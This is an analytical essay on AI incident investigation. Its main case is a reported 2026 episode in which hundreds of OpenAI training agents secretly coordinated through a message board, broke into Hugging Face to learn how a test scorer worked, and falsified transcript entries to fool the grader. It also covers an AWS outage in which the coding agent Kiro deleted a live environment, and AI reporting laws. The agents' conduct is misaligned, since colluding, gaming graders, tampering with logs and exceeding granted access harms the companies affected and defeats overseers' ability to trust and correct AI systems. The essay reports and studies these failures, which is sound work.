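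By 24 July AI executives were demanding more detail, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a technical report. Hugging Face published first, with a technical timeline that the software developer Willison (2026) called extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. According to a passage quoted by the blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Most of this record probably did not come from OpenAI, because Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events before it knew whose agents were involved.

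The timeline is less independent on the question of motive. OpenAI had contributed to it, according to Fortune (2026), and had already published its own view that the models were looking for the solutions. Hugging Face shared that view but presented it as a belief based on what its staff "were able to infer", in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A log of actions can't support a much stronger claim. An agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for clues about the marking would both search for private datasets related to the benchmark, so the search hardly helps to distinguish the two motives.

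In an August talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI also revealed that agents had been leaving each other messages through unauthorised channels during training since May, and that their attack on OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July. These details come from the outside researchers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI published its own report on the same day.

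OpenAI's report was much more damaging to the company than its July statement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July. Both statements can be true, since information known to staff often doesn't reach their leaders.

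Hindsight may make the June alert look more ominous than it did at the time. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts they saw in a normal month and how many of those were false alarms. OpenAI has not published those figures.

The company also claims that its current monitoring system, which reads chains of thought, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI can test part of this claim by running the monitor on the stored transcripts, although it revised the system after it knew what to look for. But a page helps only if somebody stops the run, and in June the staff who received the alert let the run continue.

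### How many agents, and what they wanted

Only the outside researchers reported how many agents were involved. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 had used the main message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI has never released, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of 700 depends on a broad definition of taking part, which includes searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and some agents may have joined only briefly. Hugging Face had described "an autonomous AI agent", but hundreds of agents sharing tools and credentials may have looked like a single agent to the company.

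OpenAI's August report repeated the July account that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer, the program that marks the tasks, worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the intended way. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the calculated flag.

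The researchers' version is better supported, mainly because agents that could already calculate their flags had less reason to steal answers. The researchers' figures are weaker evidence because they come from an AI classifier, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its classifications carefully. The classifier looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. If the classifications are roughly right, OpenAI's account of the motive is incomplete but not false.

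It is also the more comfortable account for OpenAI, because hundreds of agents working together to deceive a grader is a newer and more worrying problem than the familiar one of models looking up answers. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had tried to trick the evaluator, but did not present this as the reason for the attack.

Both reports attribute the agents' use of the board to impossible tasks. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent has to use cannot get it the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed, though some of the unsolved tasks may just be very hard. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also used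 the board more.

These agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike Anthropic's Mythos 5, the agents did not persuade themselves that their target was simulated. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that tried.

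### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. A planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them transcripts with the full chain of thought, about 285 for the first two visits and about 1,300 by the end. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

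On their second visit, the researchers tested how much this selection had missed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and only three of those came from an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI found six of the 15 in a closer search. It then ran a larger version of the test and concluded that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

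For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to an agent, which left one unexplained. They estimated that the new set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. That seems sound, because if missing agents had written 5 per cent of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain one or none of theirs only about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers put the share of activity recorded in the transcripts lower, at just over 90 per cent, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

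However, OpenAI found the new transcripts by looking for mentions of the board, and the researchers checked them against messages from the same board. The test would therefore not reveal whether the new transcripts were missing an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The first set, chosen by signs of intrusion, might include some agents like this, but nobody has estimated how many there were.

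### What the broader set changed

From 285 transcripts, the researchers could describe the kinds of messages on the board and how agents reasoned about ethics. They could not tell how sophisticated the cooperation was, or whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some large project.

The fuller set showed that PHASEONE was part of an agent's name. The agent that founded the board had passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some of those agents risked ruining their own chances on the test to learn something useful for the rest. The researchers could now trace the attack on Hugging Face to these joint efforts to fool the scorer. Transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion are a poor guide to the events that led to it.

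A selected set of transcripts also can't show how many agents declined to take part. Once the researchers had nearly all the transcripts, they found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began had joined in. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out, but this was rare. From the first set alone, nobody could have known whether such refusals were rare or OpenAI's search had left them out.

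OpenAI did not provide the fuller set of records straight away. On 3 August the researchers asked for broader records, but offered to continue without them if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would take time. The researchers' next draft warned that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI then measured the gap itself and invited them back. METR can't subpoena records as the NTSB can, but the prospect of a published warning may have put some of the same pressure on OpenAI.

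### Falsified transcripts

Investigators can treat an agent's recorded actions like flight-recorder data only if the agent could not alter them, and some of OpenAI's agents could. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had falsified an entry. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer, and there was little sign that they meant to mislead human investigators.

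All the falsified entries the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. This offers only limited reassurance, because subtle falsifications would be harder to find and the automated search had missed even some of the crude ones. There are better reasons to think large falsifications were rare. To falsify an entry, the agents had to take preparatory steps that appear in the transcript. They also discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, which they showed no interest in falsifying. If serious cases existed, the researchers would have expected to find some of medium severity as well, and they found none.

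Investigators normally check what a model writes about itself against the log of its actions. In these transcripts, the model's reasoning was also useful for checking the log.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs that the researchers found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both accounts can be right if graders and monitors use a different log, but OpenAI does not explain whether they do. A company that relies on transcripts to catch misbehaviour needs to know whether its agents can change them.

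The message board also had weaknesses. Any agent could post under another's name, and at least one did so by accident. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after agents had regained administrator control of Artifactory, so agents might have deleted or edited messages before then. The researchers saw failed attempts to do this but no successful ones. They had almost nothing from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced Artifactory and, by its own account, erased the messages on an earlier board. OpenAI also writes that it preserved the old system's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

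The researchers also could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into two companies' systems, but it ruled out resampling, the method that had led Anthropic to correct its account of Mythos 5. The findings about motive therefore rest mostly on what the agents wrote.

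### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

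Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking label. The Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

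Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they admit they might not have noticed if it had. They think its summaries may have been too kind to the agents and made their cooperation look more impressive than it was.

If so, some of the findings deserve more trust than others. An analyst inclined to excuse the agents would be unlikely to invent passages in which the agents admitted the attack was out of bounds, and the researchers could read those passages themselves. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is less reliable, because an overly charitable reader could easily miss such attempts. The count of messages traced to their authors falls in between, because Sol did the tracing, but OpenAI repeated the earlier version of the test and also found that most of the activity was missing.

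Having an unrelated model read a sample of the same transcripts would be a useful check. Hugging Face did something like this by accident. It first tried commercial models on its attack log, but their safety filters rejected the material, so it used GLM-5.2, a model from another developer that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI could let investigators do the same on its premises, without data leaving the building.

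### Was it independent?

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described METR and Redwood as independent, and the title of their own report also contains the word. That label can fairly be disputed. OpenAI set the dates, supplied all the transcripts and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed the researchers to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's feedback on the report's emphasis and tone.

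METR also depends on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for continued access. In a footnote, the researchers write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The footnote is a statement against interest because it gives readers a reason to distrust the report. Pressure of this kind is more likely to have softened the report's wording than to have changed the number of agents it gives or led to falsified transcripts. The report's praise for OpenAI's openness is therefore weak evidence. The praise may be deserved, but a group that hoped to be invited back would write it either way.

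What the researchers published is the best evidence that they were independent of OpenAI. Their report gives a count of the agents, which is missing from OpenAI's, and a different main motive. It also describes altered transcripts, which seem inconsistent with OpenAI's account. A group under OpenAI's control would probably not have published all that. The researchers also state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. One marked gap concerns how the research model was trained and used, which is probably an important part of why it behaved as it did.

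The limits on scope are a more serious problem than the redactions. The researchers agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled its own investigation. They also left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. On all these subjects, outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's account. The company reports, for example, that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. This explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

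Outsiders reached a fairly sound account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because OpenAI kept widening the outsiders' access and they could measure what was missing. They had no such access to OpenAI's decisions to let the June run continue and to restart the tests two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI writes that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. BP's report on the Deepwater Horizon was similarly uneven, and explained the failures on the rig much better than the decisions of BP's managers.

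## Writing and reading AI incident reports

OpenAI gave outside researchers access after its agents broke into another company. Most failures of AI agents do less damage, and outsiders usually have only the company's statement and what its employees tell reporters. One example is an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

### The Amazon outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had gone down for 13 hours the previous December. Its four unnamed sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It described the disruption as very limited,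 affecting one region and a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

Amazon sells such tools to its cloud customers, as GeekWire pointed out, so it benefits if people blame the access controls rather than the tools. The sources' motives are unknown, and readers can't tell whether all four had seen the records or some had only heard the story from colleagues.

Amazon's account and the Financial Times's conflict less than their argument suggests. Amazon accepted that AI tools played a part, though it called this "a coincidence". The Financial Times also reported the permissions problem. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and no second person had to approve these changes. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

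If the sources are right about the deletion, both explanations pass the counterfactual test. The outage would probably not have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, or if the engineer's permissions had not allowed deleting the environment. Amazon can reasonably say that permissions are easier to fix, but that doesn't show that the cause was "not AI".

Amazon also argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is true, but it doesn't show that this outage would have happened without Kiro. To judge that, we would need to know how often an engineer with the same task and permissions would have deleted the environment. If engineers would do so once in 1,000 tasks and Kiro once in 50 (invented figures), using Kiro made the outage 20 times as likely. If both would do so once in 50, it would be fair to call Kiro's involvement a "coincidence". Amazon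 said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

Several records would help to decide how much each factor mattered:

- Kiro's transcript would show what the engineer asked for and whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either someone said yes or someone had changed the setting.
- The history of the permissions would show who granted them, when, and how many other engineers had them.
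- The cloud system's own log of commands would provide a check on Kiro's record.
- Reruns of Kiro from just before the deletion would show whether its choice was a fluke.
- The internal report would show what AWS's engineers thought before the story became public. AWS never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests its managers thought the lack of review mattered, but it doesn't prove that the lack of review caused the incident.

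Amazon's statements about a second outage are harder to follow. It first told the Financial Times that the event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. All three can be true, but someone who read only the public reply could easily conclude there had been no second event.

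### How the wording changes

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the staff meeting.

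Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that had let one user's error spread too far. If the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the advice and the outdated wiki were also causes.

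The deletion is weak evidence of concealment. An editor might remove a line because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong, and outsiders can't tell which without a record of who made the change and why.

Outsiders also change accounts when they summarise them. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". The newspaper's sources had said engineers allowed Kiro to make the changes. The entry mentions Amazon's explanation but treats a malfunction of the AI system as the direct cause.

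Other researchers use such entries as data. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,001 AI incidents from three databases for *Whose Risks Count?*, including 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. They screened the monitor's reports first, but screening cannot recover unpublished transcripts.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for deciding which records an investigation needs. It sorts possible causes into three groups and links each group to the evidence that could test it. The examples below from the AWS outage are possibilities, not findings.

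| Factors | What they cover | Possible example at AWS | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | Kiro's software did not treat deletion as needing special approval | Documentation, change logs, exact version |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | Permission to delete a live environment | Prompts, permissions, error messages, the state of the tools before and after |
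| Cognitive | Mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | Kiro overlooked a smaller repair | Reasoning text, actions and their timing |

"Cognitive" here describes visible mistakes, without implying that an agent thinks as people do. The groups are linked because a flaw in the system or its surroundings can lead the agent to make a mistake. The model's reasoning text and actions can help investigate all three groups, though Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning isn't always faithful.

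Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Copilot may have mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults need different remedies, and the public advisories don't show which one occurred. To find out, investigators would need the logs, the reasoning text and a record of what Microsoft changed.

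Developers can't publish everything, because logs contain private data and documentation contains trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that an incident report include redacted logs, the exact model version, basic settings and a description of the agent's tools. The developer would keep the complete records and give them to investigators on request. It would also give investigators secure access to the same version of the model, which they need for resampling.

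This only works if the records last long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. The Financial Times published its story about two months after the AWS outage, so under a 30-day rule the transcript would have been deleted by then unless someone had decided to keep it.

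The framework also has no obvious place for management decisions. AWS's lack of mandatory peer review, for example, shaped the context but was not part of the task, the tools or the information. HFACS, the aviation system that partly inspired the framework, has levels for supervision and the organisation. Analysts disagreed about HFACS categories in the Australian military tests, and Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two people would sort the same AI incident the same way.

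### What is still lacking

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., July 2026) found little consistency in how regulators and researchers define, detect and report AI incidents. Some definitions include near misses and others require actual harm. No widely used system collects reports of AI near misses, although aviation has relied on such reports for decades. It is also unsettled whether a report should contain enough evidence to explain the failure or just enough to show that someone should investigate.

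Detection is also patchy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also read the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Only about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, though the companies may do more in private.

Sidhu and colleagues propose tamper-evident logs, which would have helped with the falsified transcripts at OpenAI. They also propose a report form in which reporters first describe observable behaviour, without explaining it, and then give suspected causes in a separate section. That would have suited the AWS outage, because "Kiro deleted the environment" describes what happened, while "misconfigured permissions" is an explanation of why. Reporters mark dates and the number of people harmed as known, estimated or unknown,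 and can add to an initial report later.

The form for initial and follow-up reports is weaker on evidence. A company can tick "user behaviour" as a suspected cause without stating what supports this, what other causes it considered or which logs it has lost. Providing these details would be little extra work for an honest company.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have been more precise about when companies must report an AI incident than about how they must explain it. Under the EU AI Act, a company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident but allows 72 hours.

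The EU asks for the most information about causes. In its draft form, the European Commission asks what went wrong and what probably caused it, and leaves the root cause to the final report. Under the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Ezell and colleagues quote, companies that signed would also report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse what had contributed to the model's harmful outputs. In California, a developer has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model, but doesn't have to explain the cause.

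The rules on evidence differ in the same way. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, providers must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. SB 53 has no similar rule for an agent's transcripts.

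European authorities can demand technical documentation from providers. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't set up an investigation of the developer's records. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An annual audit could check whether a company keeps good records, but may come too late to examine a transcript the company deleted after 30 days.

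Narrow definitions exclude many incidents. California's law covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody and were mainly trying to fool an imagined scorer, so the law might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. It almost certainly would not have covered the AWS outage.

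Even a good report may never reach the public. Allmendinger and colleagues note that reports of serious incidents under the AI Act go to the authorities. Secrecy can encourage companies to disclose more, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the explanation in the report with the company's press release.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must also disclose important risks to investors in securities filings, and they can be held liable for misleading them. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether AI incidents appear in these filings. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on media reports, to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

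Companies named only 4 of the 307 incidents in their filings and mentioned another 3 through a related legal consequence. Filings for 278 incidents contained general language about AI risks, but this language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. The disclosed incidents tended to involve financial losses or formal legal action, including losses of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise. The researchers found no sign that companies disclosed more severe incidents more often, but seven disclosures are too few to rule it out.

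This shows that silence in a filing is almost no evidence that nothing happened. If companies omit 98.7 per cent of such incidents, and those without an incident never report one, silence lowers the probability of an incident only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. The omissions don't show that companies broke the law, because companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

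Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar result in a larger sample of 1,901 incidents. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. Half of the 1,901 involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next regular filing. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, but only 2 per cent of harms such as disinformation, which fall on society and seldom cost the company anything.

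Both studies used incidents that had already become public, so neither can show how many failures companies kept to themselves. They also left out private companies, even though OpenAI had more incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

### Who should investigate

The developer can start investigating at once and already has the logs. For a short outage that harmed nobody, an outside inquiry would probably cost more than it was worth. Amazon says it has reviewed its own failures for more than two decades, whether or not they affected customers. But a company can keep the review private and publish only its conclusion. Ezell and colleagues also note that developers have little incentive to share their findings and may not use the best methods of analysis. Anthropic did correct its own explanation in September, but it had far more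 evidence than most of its readers will have.

An invited outsider can check the developer's account without waiting for a new law, as researchers from METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. But the developer decides whether to invite anyone, which questions they may ask and what they may publish. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sincere, but readers have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed.

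A public body with subpoena power could investigate a company without being invited. It could order the company to preserve transcripts and a copy of the model, and demand the messages in which managers decided to continue a test. At Amazon, such a body could have obtained Kiro's transcript and every draft of the internal documents. It could also compare failures across companies, which no single developer can do.

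A new agency might lack the expertise to analyse an AI failure and have to rely on the company's engineers, as the NTSB relied on Hyundai's. It could investigate only a small share of incidents. If its findings led to prosecutions, engineers would have a reason to say less. It could also keep its evidence confidential and leave the public no better informed. Ezell and colleagues suggest that agencies publish part of the data, or regular reports on trends. Lawmakers could encourage engineers to be candid by separating the investigators from the agency that issues fines, as the FAA did when it sent pilots' reports to NASA.

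Some American proposals are more modest. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, for a national database where companies could report incidents. It would help researchers find patterns, but it would settle a dispute like Amazon's only if someone could also demand the records.

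The case for subpoena power is strongest when a failure causes serious harm or when investigators need to find out what managers knew, since managers have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves.

### Reading a report

Readers can judge a report claim by claim, whoever wrote it. In the AWS dispute, there are fairly good grounds for believing that Kiro was involved, since Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree that it was. The claim that permissions mattered is also credible, but neither side published a test of how much Kiro's own choice mattered. There is almost no public evidence about why Kiro chose to delete the environment.

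| Question | Sequence | Cause | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the record? | Usually the company that ran the agent | Whoever has the system and can rerun it | The person or company under suspicion; for an agent, the model that wrote the reasoning text |
| Is there an independent copy? | Look for logs from the servers the agent contacted | Look for a second team that repeated the test | Look for messages from before the failure; a model's reasoning seldom has an outside record |
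| What is missing? | Gaps in time, altered entries, transcripts the company chose not to share | Permissions, training history, similar runs that ended safely | Doubts nobody wrote down, managers' discussions, full reasoning behind a summary |
| Which rival explanation did the authors test? | That the log is incomplete or false | That the failure would have happened without this factor | That the agent or person would have acted the same way without the stated reason |
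| How much confidence has the claim earned? | High if independent records agree; moderate if the company holds the only copy | High if removing the factor reliably prevents the failure; low if the authors only list it | Usually low; moderate if behaviour changes as the stated reason predicts |
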